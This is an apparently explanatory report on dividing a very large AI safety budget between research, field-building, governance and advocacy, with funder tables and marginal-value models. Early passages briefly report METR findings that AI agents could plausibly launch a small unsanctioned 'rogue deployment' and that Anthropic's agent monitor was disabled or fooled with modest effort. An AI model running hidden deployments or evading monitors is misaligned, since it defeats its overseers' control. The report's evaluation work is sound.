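# How to divide a very large AI safety budget between technical research, field-building, governance and advocacy

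## What choice does a very large donor to AI safety face?

AI safety work aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its main concern is catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility that AI leads to deaths on a vast scale or that people permanently lose control of AI systems. A donor with $1 billion to spend on reducing that risk must decide how much to give to technical research, field-building, governance work and advocacy, without market prices or an agreed measure of results to guide the choice.

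Much of the concern rests on forecasts, but evaluators have begun to look for the danger in existing systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one such study. The nonprofit, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. This falls well short of a catastrophe, though METR expects sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

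### Four kinds of spending

Technical research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems safe. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (finding out how a model produces its outputs) and security (protecting models against theft and misuse). METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes a typical project, an attempt to measure how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour by AI agents and to find patterns that would help researchers predict how effective a monitor will be.

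Field-building is spending that increases the number or quality of people and organisations working on AI safety. One example is funding for MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors.

Governance work covers policy research, standards, independent evaluation, and helping governments and companies design and apply rules. In October 2024, for instance, METR sent the US Bureau of Industry and Security suggestions on a proposed rule about what developers of advanced models should report to the government.

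Advocacy means trying to persuade the public or lawmakers through media, organising, lobbying or election campaigns. For example, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies the US Congress.

These categories overlap in practice. METR often does technical research and governance work in the same project. Early in 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks testing the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and managed to disable or fool it with modest effort. The test produced a scientific finding about monitors and was also an outside check on a company. In September 2026 METR published its president Chris Painter's written testimony to the US Senate on incidents involving AI agents. A donor could classify the cost of that testimony as helping government or as persuading lawmakers.

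The Horizon Fellowship combines field-building with governance work. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), it places experts in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that fellows work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Horizon responded that the fellowship does not exist to pursue particular policies. A donor who funds both the fellows and lobbying will find that defence harder to sustain.

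The four uses also depend on one another. Dickens, in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, reviewed 34 areas of work for the think tank Rethink Priorities and argued that technical and policy research reduce risk only when governments and AI companies adopt the recommendations. Suppose a new safeguard would remove 2% of the total risk if companies used it, and there is a 10% chance that they will, so the expected reduction is 0.2%. Research that doubles the safeguard's effect would raise this to 0.4%, as would advocacy that doubles the chance of adoption, and doing both would raise it to 0.8%. Money for research can therefore be worth more when somebody is also paying for adoption. Dickens's premise is probably too strong for research that companies want anyway, such as better monitoring of their own agents, which they may adopt without a campaign.

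### Choosing between causes and within one

Much of the reasoning that AI safety funders use comes from effective altruism, a movement that took its name in 2011. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) describes it as two linked projects: using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and using the findings to try to improve the world. "Good" here provisionally means people's wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The definition concerns how to use whatever money a person has already decided to give and includes no duty to give, so it suits a donor who has committed a billion and only has to decide where it should go.

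Cause prioritisation means comparing whole problems by how much good further resources would do in each. MacAskill and Pummer (2020), in *Effective Altruism*, link it to impartiality, since someone who counts everyone's wellbeing equally should not prefer a problem merely because of a personal connection to it. Coefficient Giving, a very large funder known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, argues for it on practical grounds in *Strategic Cause Selection*. It regards the choice of cause as a philanthropist's most important decision, and judges causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. It notes that cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times as much research funding. Some funds now make such comparisons on behalf of smaller donors. Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund, for example, pools contributions and divides them between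 global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

Comparing global health with AI risk is much harder than comparing two diseases. MacAskill and Pummer cite an estimate by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that it costs around $3,500 to prevent a death from malaria by distributing bednets. At that price, $1 billion would prevent about 286,000 deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by one in ten thousand. That would save 800,000 lives in expectation, far more than bednets would. If the reduction were one in a hundred thousand, it would save 80,000, far fewer than bednets would. Nobody can measure the reduction precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

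The comparison changes again if future people count. MacAskill and Pummer note that the Earth could host around 10 million billion people over the next billion years, so even a slight cut in the risk of extinction might outweigh any certain benefit today. Critics distrust this method because it lets a tiny probability of a huge gain outweigh almost anything. MacAskill and Pummer reply that effective altruism does not assume a particular way to weigh small probabilities or future lives, and that reasonable people disagree on both. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't help the donor decide how to weigh them.

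A donor who has chosen AI risk can use the same reasoning to compare research with advocacy, just as a health donor compares malaria with cancer, though it fits less well. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes the method as Open Philanthropy used it for global health, and explicitly excludes the funder's work on catastrophic risks. The method relies on costs and outcomes being similar enough to compare, and on a common unit into which Open Philanthropy converts both health and income. AI safety has no such unit, but the logic of the method still applies even where the numbers are guesses.

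### What the next dollar changes

Oehlsen explains that logic with the example of a grantmaker who must choose between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer in the United States. In 2019 malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while cancers killed roughly 7,420 in high-income countries. Seasonal preventive drugs for malaria cost between $5 and $6.50 per child a year. The grantmaker therefore starts with the best malaria opportunities. As these run out, each further dollar saves fewer lives, until a dollar for cancer treatment would save as many. From that point the grantmaker funds both.

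The best choice at every step depends on marginal value, the good that the next dollar does, rather than on the average good done by each dollar so far. Suppose a training programme spends $10 million on 100 fellows and 20 of them go on to work in AI safety, an average cost of $500,000 per new worker. With another $1 million, the programme could admit ten applicants it would otherwise have rejected, but perhaps only one of them would stay in the field. The marginal cost would then be $1 million per new worker, twice the average, so a donor who judged the programme by its record would overrate the new grant.

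Suppose a donor divides a budget *B* into four amounts, *x*₁ to *x*₄, and *V*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is the good that each amount does. The donor wants to maximize the total good. Economists' rule is that, at the best division, the marginal value *V*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) is the same for every use that receives money, and any use whose first dollar would do less good than that receives nothing.

Equalizing marginal values does not mean spending equal amounts, because one use may take most of the budget before its marginal value falls to the level of the others. The rule also assumes that marginal value falls as spending rises. Oehlsen thinks this is true of most causes, especially when the money comes from a single source. It may not be true of advocacy, where a small campaign could go unnoticed and achieve nothing while a larger one achieves a good deal. The four marginal values also depend on one another, because adoption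 affects the value of research, so a donor has to reconsider the whole division whenever one part of it changes.

Marginal value also depends on what other people would do. A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose a donor gives a research group $1 million that a foundation would otherwise have given. The group is no better off, and the donor has in effect paid for whatever the foundation does with the $1 million it kept, which might be an excellent grant elsewhere or no grant at all.

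An organisation's room for more funding is the amount it can still spend at or above the funding bar, which is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. In its November 2025 report, METR estimated that each of its three main workstreams could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and it described a programme ranging from risk assessments to the investigation of AI incidents. The two figures are not directly comparable, because commitments are promises and may cover several years. They do suggest that an organisation's room can grow quickly, and that a donor who treated the earlier figure as a ceiling would have stopped too soon. A donor could also give too much, because plans tend to expand when money is on offer, and a longer list of projects does not prove that the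 last of them clears the bar.

In AI safety, timelines are estimates of how soon AI will be able to do most work that people do, including AI research. They matter because grants take time to produce results. A six-year doctoral scholarship that begins in 2026 produces a researcher in 2032, which is little use to a donor who expects AI systems to be doing most of the research by 2029. A three-month fellowship might still help. Some people also think funders should spend more if timelines are short. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* assumes that little time remains, and calls for spending across the field to reach $1 billion to $50 billion a year within two to three years. It favours better salaries and faster growth for existing organisations, and large grants for using AI to do safety work. At that rate, the donor's whole $1 billion would last the field a year at most.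 A donor who thinks longer timelines are more likely has less reason to accept these figures.

### Why the size of the budget matters

A donor of $10,000 can look for the best funding gap in the field as it stands. One small project that lacks a few months' rent or salary may be enough to use the money, and the gift will not alter anyone else's plans. A donor of $1 billion cannot work this way. METR estimated in late 2025 that it had room for $15 million, and the donor would need about 67 organisations with that much room to place the money. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund directed just over $1 million to frontier AI projects in six months. At that pace, granting $1 billion would take nearly 500 years.

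Small grants are still valuable. EA Funds, which is launching a Transformative AI Fund, argues that new projects will keep starting small however much money reaches the field, and that the occasional great success makes up for many grants with modest returns or none. But $1 billion in grants of $100,000 means 10,000 grants, and somebody has to investigate each one. A very large donor will therefore tend to make bigger grants, and eventually to fund things that nobody would choose for the first $1 million. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* lists some of these, including bounties that reward AI systems for reporting misaligned behaviour in themselves or other systems. It proposes them for when the best funding gaps have been filled, and says that much better opportunities exist now.

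A large donor can also shape the organisations it supports. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, received general support grants from Coefficient Giving of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026, according to its *Support us* page. A research group can hire and plan around a grant as large as the second, and would probably have to cut back if the funder left.

Unlike a small donor, a very large one can raise salaries across the field. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 safety researchers earning $200,000 each, a donor might attract 100 more by offering $300,000. The new researchers would cost $30 million a year. If employers then had to match the offer for the existing 1,000, the field's wage bill would rise by a further $100 million, bringing the annual cost of each additional researcher to $1.3 million. The raises would not be entirely wasted, since they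 might keep people who would otherwise leave for AI companies, but a donor who budgets only for the new researchers' salaries will underestimate the cost of growth.

A very large donor also affects how much other donors give. When Coefficient Giving launched its Lead Exposure Action Fund in 2024, philanthropic spending on lead poisoning was only $10–15 million a year. The fund deployed $42 million in its first year, more than tripling the previous rate. Coefficient Giving says that its multi-year commitments show other funders it is serious and can bring in more money, though it has an interest in that view. Smaller donors could just as easily conclude that the problem no longer needs them and give elsewhere. A $1 billion donation would therefore add more than $1 billion to the field if it attracted other donors, and less if it drove them away. If they left, its counterfactual impact would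 depend partly on where they gave instead.

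## How much money is there, and where does it go now?

Philanthropic funders expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than three times the roughly $570 million they gave in 2025. Both totals are sums of the entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund, which runs an open platform for grants and is a small funder, draws on funders' websites, job adverts and private messages. It warns that many of the numbers are best guesses.

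| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page that Longview later removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare |
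| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100M | Target; over $60M raised or granted by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Grants recommended in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected total of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost $0 | $11M | Grants to 1 November, extrapolated |
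| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | About $10M | €50M pledge spread over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Grants to 1 November, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Mostly its predecessor's remaining money |

Most of the figures in the 2026 column are forecasts, and such forecasts have been both too low and too high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose funding the investor Jaan Tallinn set up, expected its main round to recommend $14–28 million and ended at $63 million. Lightcone Commons, which pools several donors' money, planned a first round of $15–25 million and now expects $45 million. But the Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, and Manifund found no sign that the money had arrived.

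The 13 funders are also less independent of each other than they appear. More than half of the field's philanthropic money in 2026 depends largely on one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also paid for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and offered about $5 million for Lightcone's first round.

A donor who spent $1 billion evenly over five years would add $200 million a year. That would have raised the 2025 total by 35% but would raise the 2026 total by only 11%. If returns diminish as total spending grows, a grant that looked excellent in 2025 may look ordinary now.

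The table leaves out government funding, AI companies' spending on their own safety researchers, and gifts in kind such as computing power. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history built on a database of events and grants, attributes $159 million to the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million to ARIA, a British research funding agency. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised British safety and security research computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years.

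### Why Coefficient Giving's totals disagree

Coefficient Giving is so large that how it counts its funding affects any estimate for the field. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

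Coefficient's public grants database gives different totals. Manifund calculated a total of $409 million for 2025 by adding the amounts on the pages for two Coefficient funds: $324 million for AI and $85 million for opportunities in global catastrophic risk. For 2026, the same two pages showed $287 million, less than Coefficient committed in August.

Coefficient publishes many grants late and some not at all. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for the new alignment organisation Resolution, was still missing from the database months after the announcement. Coefficient also seems to change the dates or categories of old grants, since the 2025 total for its catastrophic-risk fund fell by $12 million in two weeks. That fund and Coefficient's own series also differ in scope. The fund is not limited to AI, and the description of the series doesn't mention governance work, which Coefficient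 also supports.

The $1 billion for 2026 also includes multi-year commitments, such as more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI. The $22.7 million grant that Epoch AI lists for October 2026 is almost exactly a third of that renewal, so it is probably the first year's share. If commitments averaged two and a half years, $1 billion would pay for about $400 million of work a year.

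TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities recommended by GiveWell. That leaves about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animals and everything else, yet Coefficient's AI commitments alone exceed $1 billion. The two figures probably use different accounting, and a donor should not add them together.

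### How the money divides between the four kinds

None of the large funders appears to publish a split between technical research, field-building, governance work and advocacy. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Open Philanthropy's grant list under its old name, puts all four under one label. Judging by their titles, four of its grants fall into different categories: $615,000 for cryptographic methods of auditing AI (technical research), $442,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI (field-building), $3 million to the same centre for general support (governance work), and $2.3 million for Global Shield (advocacy).

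Coefficient's published totals suggest that in 2025 roughly 38% of its AI safety funding went to technical safety, 47% to security and field-building, and 14% to everything else, including governance work and advocacy. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Technical safety, security and field-building together received $351 million, which leaves $194 million for security and field-building. The database total was $409 million, which leaves $58 million for everything else.

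Security counts as technical research, so the true share for research is higher than 38%, but Coefficient does not say how much of the $194 million went to security. The $58 million is the least reliable number, because the database omits some grants and includes others that have little to do with AI. Even if the real figure were twice as high, technical research and field-building would still have received three quarters of the money. There is no way to separate governance from advocacy in the remainder.

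The few large commitments that Coefficient has named for 2026 lean further towards research. Resolution, Redwood, Epoch AI and a planned institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety account for about $308 million. If the first two count as technical research, Epoch AI as governance work and the institute as field-building, research gets 75% of that money. But Coefficient chose these grants as examples of its ambition, and they make up less than a third of its expected total.

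The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its individual grants, which total $34.3 million across 88 grants in 2025 and $63.1 million across 115 in 2026. It groups them by the values its evaluators apply. In 2026 the evaluators recommended $31.2 million in the "Freedom" track, $13.5 million in the "Main" track and $8 million in the "Fairness" track. A further $10.4 million came from an average of the evaluators. Readers can't tell from these labels whether a grant paid for research or lobbying.

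Somebody would have to classify each recipient by hand, and many cases are debatable. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a $165,000 grant to the Agent Foundations Field Network as support for technical research, though building a network of researchers is also field-building. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches, which suggests a larger share for governance work and advocacy than at Coefficient but does not give a percentage.

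Some smaller funders are easier to categorize. Schmidt Sciences mainly supports academic research, BlueDot and GTR fund individuals and new projects, and Astralis focuses on governance and on building the field in Europe and Asia. Together these four expect to give about $141 million in 2026, under 8% of the total. The OpenAI Foundation and Longview account for almost a quarter of the total, and neither has published a breakdown of its giving.

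Grant databases help only a little in showing where the money goes. Manifund's *Trace* (2026) combines many funders' records, but AI assigns most of its cause labels and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts $24.6 million for technical work and $18.4 million for governance in 2023. Over the field's whole history, it assigns $326 million of about $764 million to field-building, but that $326 million includes government programmes that could just as well count as governance work or technical research.

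Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 total was general support for OpenAI, which has since become one of the leading developers of advanced AI. Labeling that grant as technical safety makes the growth in safety research look much larger than it was.

### What Anthropic's flotation adds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels through which Anthropic stock could reach charity. The values below use the 23 November closing price of $87.64.

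| Source | Value | Legal position | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74B | Anthropic has transferred the shares to a company it wholly owns | Undecided |
| Employees' pledges and company match | About $70B | Anthropic matches pledges under written plan terms | Largely up to employees |
| Founders' pledges | $118B | Not legally binding | Undecided |

The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, which was 5% of Anthropic counting all the shares it might have to issue. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. This is firmer than a promise because the shares have already moved, but they have moved only to a subsidiary. Anthropic has not announced a timetable for paying money out or disclosed much about how it will govern the fund.

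About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for each share that newer staff pledge. At $95 a share, TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the match at $53 billion. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Many will use donor-advised funds, accounts that let people take a tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. These funds have no minimum payout, whereas private foundations must distribute at least 5% of their assets each year (Fortune, 2026).

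The founders' pledge is the largest of the three and the easiest to abandon. All seven founders have promised 80% of their shares, but Anthropic's stock-market filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. In *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) valued the pledges at $79.4 billion in October, using the last private share price. A month later, the same pledges were worth $118 billion.

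All three together cover about 3 billion shares, so each $1 move in the share price changes their combined value by about $3 billion. Potential giving fell by about $72 billion between the first trade, at $111.50, and the close two trading days later.

Anthropic has not reserved any of this money for AI safety. It says the Public Benefit Fund could support nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, including to address AI's effects on workers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the founders' pledge mainly as a response to the concentration of wealth. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes global health and animal welfare charities preparing to appeal to employees. Many employees may well care about AI safety, given where they work, but they are not obliged to fund it.

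### The OpenAI Foundation's stake and payments

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At the $850 billion valuation that Ransohoff (2026) used in May in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, its stake was worth about $220 billion. Because a nonprofit already owns these shares, no founder can change his mind and withdraw them. But a critic in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* objects that the foundation remains closely tied to OpenAI, whereas the conversion of Californian health insurers in the 1990s created foundations governed separately from the companies.

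The foundation has paid out a tiny fraction of its wealth. In June 2026 it planned to invest more than $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes, which include curing diseases and supporting civil society. By late September, according to Inside Philanthropy figures cited by Manifund, it had announced commitments of $815 million, approved grant agreements worth over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. The $1 billion goal counts approved agreements, so the foundation could meet it before recipients have most of the money.

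Only part of this is for AI safety. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers model safety but also biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November it had not published a list of those grants. Manifund's figure of $250 million for 2026 should therefore be treated with much more caution than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $64 million.

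### How much could arrive each year?

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimates that AI wealth will add about $37 billion a year to what donors intend to give. She counts $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation's stake, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees, and assumes that donors will spend 10% of this $370 billion each year. The founders' figure assumes that they own 13% of a $900 billion company and give away 80% of their stake. She considers the 10% rate conservative because foundations typically pay out 5–9% and donor-advised funds 20–25%.

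If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15% a year, the same method would give $111 billion a year, which Ransohoff rounds to about $100 billion. If the companies halved in value and donors spent 5%, it would give about $9 billion. Her estimate predates Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and was made before the company went public. With the November values for Anthropic and no change for OpenAI, the assets total about $480 billion, and spending 10% a year would come to $48 billion.

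In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, accepts that 10% is plausible. But he stresses that the value of the assets and the speed of giving are both highly uncertain, especially in the early years. Ransohoff describes her figure as a spending target, which donors may miss if they cannot find enough projects they like.

Her estimate of $37 billion a year covers every cause. If 5% went to AI safety, that would be $1.85 billion a year, as much as all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. At 1%, it would be $370 million, a useful addition but less than the growth in Coefficient's commitments between 2025 and 2026. A donor deciding what the field will still need in 2028 has to guess this percentage with little evidence.

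AI safety has already lost one major source of expected funding. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave the field an estimated $32 million between February and August 2022. When the exchange collapsed that November, the grants stopped and some recipients had to return money. TNW points out that the new wealth is similarly vulnerable, because a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies. Coefficient offers some protection because its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune, but that is also technology wealth and could fall at the same time.

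## How can a dollar for research be compared with a dollar for advocacy?

A research grant might produce a better way of detecting deception in AI models, while an advocacy grant might help pass a law that requires companies to look for it. No single measurement covers both results, and each is hard to value on its own. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* lists original research and political advocacy among the areas where ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis is extremely hard, because nobody knows how long a discovery will take and political circumstances keep shifting. Funders therefore break the question into parts they can estimate separately.

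### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The best-known way of doing this began at Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, later turned its three criteria into ratios:

| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Importance | Good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved |
| Tractability | Percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | Percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

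Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves good done per extra dollar, which is what the donor wants to know.

Suppose a line of work receives $100 million a year, solving the whole problem would be worth 1,000 units of good, and doubling the spending would solve 2% of the problem. At that rate, an extra $1 million would increase spending by 1% and solve 0.02% of the problem, which is worth 0.2 units. If the same work received $10 million a year, an extra $1 million would be a 10% increase and would do ten times as much good. In his review for Rethink Priorities, Dickens concluded that advocacy and communication aimed at getting policies adopted were neglected, which counts in their favour under this calculation.

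The formula works well for a donor with $10,000, who barely changes how neglected a field is, but it overestimates what a donor with $1 billion can achieve. In the $100 million field, $1 billion is a 1,000% increase, so the formula predicts that it would solve 20% of the problem. That assumes the tenth extra $100 million achieves as much as the first. If instead each doubling of funding solves 2%, the elevenfold increase is about three and a half doublings and solves only about 7%. The last million dollars does roughly an eleventh as much good as the first, because by then the field is no longer neglected.

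Tractability can also change with funding. A commenter on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gave the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. Doubling the funding covers another 1% of the cost if funders have already put in $10 million, and another 10% if they have put in $100 million. Tractability is ten times higher in the second case and neglectedness ten times lower, so an extra dollar does the same good in both. Anyone who looked only at neglectedness would wrongly prefer the first. *Against neglectedness* argues more generally that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight, and *Evaluation Frameworks* treats the whole formula as a proxy for marginal impact.

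How broadly the donor defines each use can also decide the result. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so malaria looks more pressing than global health. Similarly, "lobbying for one popular bill" would probably look better than "technical research", and "improving the monitors that companies already use" better than "advocacy". A fair comparison needs categories of similar breadth.

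AI companies also do some safety research because it improves their products, so a donor who doubles philanthropic spending on research may increase the total effort by much less than 100%. 80,000 Hours leaves indirect work like this out of its neglectedness score and gives the problem a lower tractability score instead.

These scores are also coarse. On 80,000 Hours' scale, two points represent a tenfold difference, and the organization is reasonably confident in a comparison only when two problems differ by at least four points, or a factor of 100. The scores are precise enough to identify an overlooked cause, but not to determine whether research is worth twice as much as advocacy, or the reverse, which a donor dividing $1 billion between them may need to know.

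### Logarithmic returns

To predict what a large gift will do, a donor needs to know how quickly returns diminish. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford University's former Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas that contain many different problems. Under this law, total benefits rise with the logarithm of spending, so every doubling adds the same amount. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent.

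He reasons that problems vary enormously in cost but less in the benefit of solving them, and that people tend to solve the cheapest ones first. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally worth solving. The first $10 million solves ten of them. The next ten take another $100 million, and the last ten take another $1 billion.

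Some historical evidence fits this pattern. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would produce. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also grown roughly in a straight line while spending rose exponentially, though Cotton-Barratt accepts that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only reason. He applies logarithmic returns to lobbying for a range of related policy changes as well as to research, which gives a donor a common starting point for both.

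The law holds only "over a reasonable range". Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than logarithmic at the start of a field and lower near its end. He cites a study that counted first-rate contributors and found logarithmic growth in mature fields but square-root growth in new ones. With square-root returns, a field that quadruples its spending doubles its output. AI safety is young, so its returns may be falling more slowly than the logarithmic rule implies, although the number of good contributors is an uncertain measure of progress.

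The rule can fail for advocacy. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes and has 48, and each extra vote costs $5 million to win. The first $10 million achieves nothing, the next $5 million passes the bill, and any money after that is wasted. Opponents may also respond by spending more, which is rarely a problem for research on how neural networks work.

Uncertainty about the threshold smooths out the jump. Cotton-Barratt argued in an earlier post that expected benefits often rise logarithmically even for a single problem, provided nobody knows how difficult it is. Suppose a law will cost between $1 million and $1 billion to pass, and each tenfold range is equally likely. Spending $10 million then gives a one-in-three chance of success, and spending $100 million gives two in three. The rule is therefore more plausible for a long effort to change AI policy than for the final week before a close vote,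 when campaigners know roughly how many votes they lack.

### Moving money until marginal values are equal

If the last $1 million for research adds 3 units of good and another $1 million for advocacy would add 5, moving $1 million from research to advocacy gains 2 units without increasing the budget. A donor can keep making such gains until the two values are equal, which is the reason for the rule of equal marginal values.

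An invented example shows how this works with four uses. Let the value of spending *x* million dollars on a use be

*V*(*x*) = *a* · ln(1 + *x*/*k*)

The number *a* sets how much each doubling of spending is worth once spending is large, and *k* sets how quickly returns fall. The first $1 million is worth about *a*/*k*, and by the time spending reaches *k*, another million is worth half as much. If returns depend only on the logarithm of total spending, *k* is the amount that other people already spend.

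| Use | *a* (invented) | *k* (invented) | Share of $100M | Share of $1B | Share of $10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 4 | 200 | $0 | $440M | $4,040M |
| Field-building | 2 | 50 | $50M | $270M | $2,070M |
| Governance work | 2 | 50 | $50M | $270M | $2,070M |
| Advocacy | 2 | 300 | $0 | $20M | $1,820M |

The marginal value of each use is *a*/(*k* + *x*). At the start this is 0.04 each for field-building and governance work, 0.02 for technical research and about 0.007 for advocacy. The first $100 million is therefore split equally between field-building and governance work, which lowers the marginal value of each to 0.02. Technical research then starts to receive money too. Advocacy gets nothing until the budget reaches $900 million, when the marginal value of the other three has fallen to that of advocacy's first dollar.

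For larger budgets, each use receives *x* = *a*/*λ* − *k*, where *λ* is the common marginal value. The four amounts must add up to the budget *B*, and the values of *a* and *k* in the table sum to 10 and 600, so *λ* = 10/(*B* + 600). With $1 billion, *λ* is 0.00625 and technical research receives 4/0.00625 − 200 = $440 million. With $10 billion, *λ* is about 0.00094.

Advocacy's share rises from nothing at $100 million to 2% at $1 billion and 18% at $10 billion. A small donor and a large one could therefore be right to give advocacy different shares even if they hold the same beliefs about it. For a small budget, the ranking of the areas depends on *a*/*k*, the value of the first dollar spent on each. As the budget grows, *k* matters less and the shares approach the proportions of *a*, which here are 40% for technical research and 20% for each of the other three areas.

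The formula is the same for governance work and advocacy, so the donor's beliefs about the two uses determine how much each receives. If the two swap their values of *k*, advocacy receives $50 million of the $100 million budget and governance work receives nothing. With a $1 billion budget and the same swap, advocacy receives $270 million and governance work $20 million.

Small differences in those beliefs matter a great deal. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) describes how Coefficient and GiveWell each estimated the value of the same grants. For GiveWell's grants, mostly direct health services with strong evidence, Coefficient's estimates were on average only 1.11 times GiveWell's. For a sample of Coefficient's own grants, which include riskier policy and research work, Coefficient's estimates were roughly three times GiveWell's. If advocacy's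 *a* were tripled in the example, its share of $1 billion would rise from $20 million to $386 million. If it were a third as large, advocacy would get nothing. Two careful evaluators could easily disagree by that much about AI policy, where the evidence is weaker than in global health.

When returns diminish, the split doesn't have to be close to the best one to achieve most of the possible value, but concentrating everything on one use loses a lot. With the original numbers, giving $250 million to each of the four uses achieves 95% of the greatest possible value, while putting all $1 billion into technical research achieves only 59%. This reason for dividing a budget is separate from worldview diversification, in which a donor splits a budget between competing sets of beliefs.

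Equalizing marginal values doesn't work for a campaign with a threshold, because the first dollars appear worthless. The donor has to compare the whole campaign with whatever else the same money could do. In the example, cutting the $1 billion budget by $100 million lowers its total value by about 0.65 units, so a $100 million campaign that works only at full size is worth funding only if its expected value is more than that. Funding half of the campaign would be worse than funding all of it or none of it.

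### When research and advocacy depend on each other

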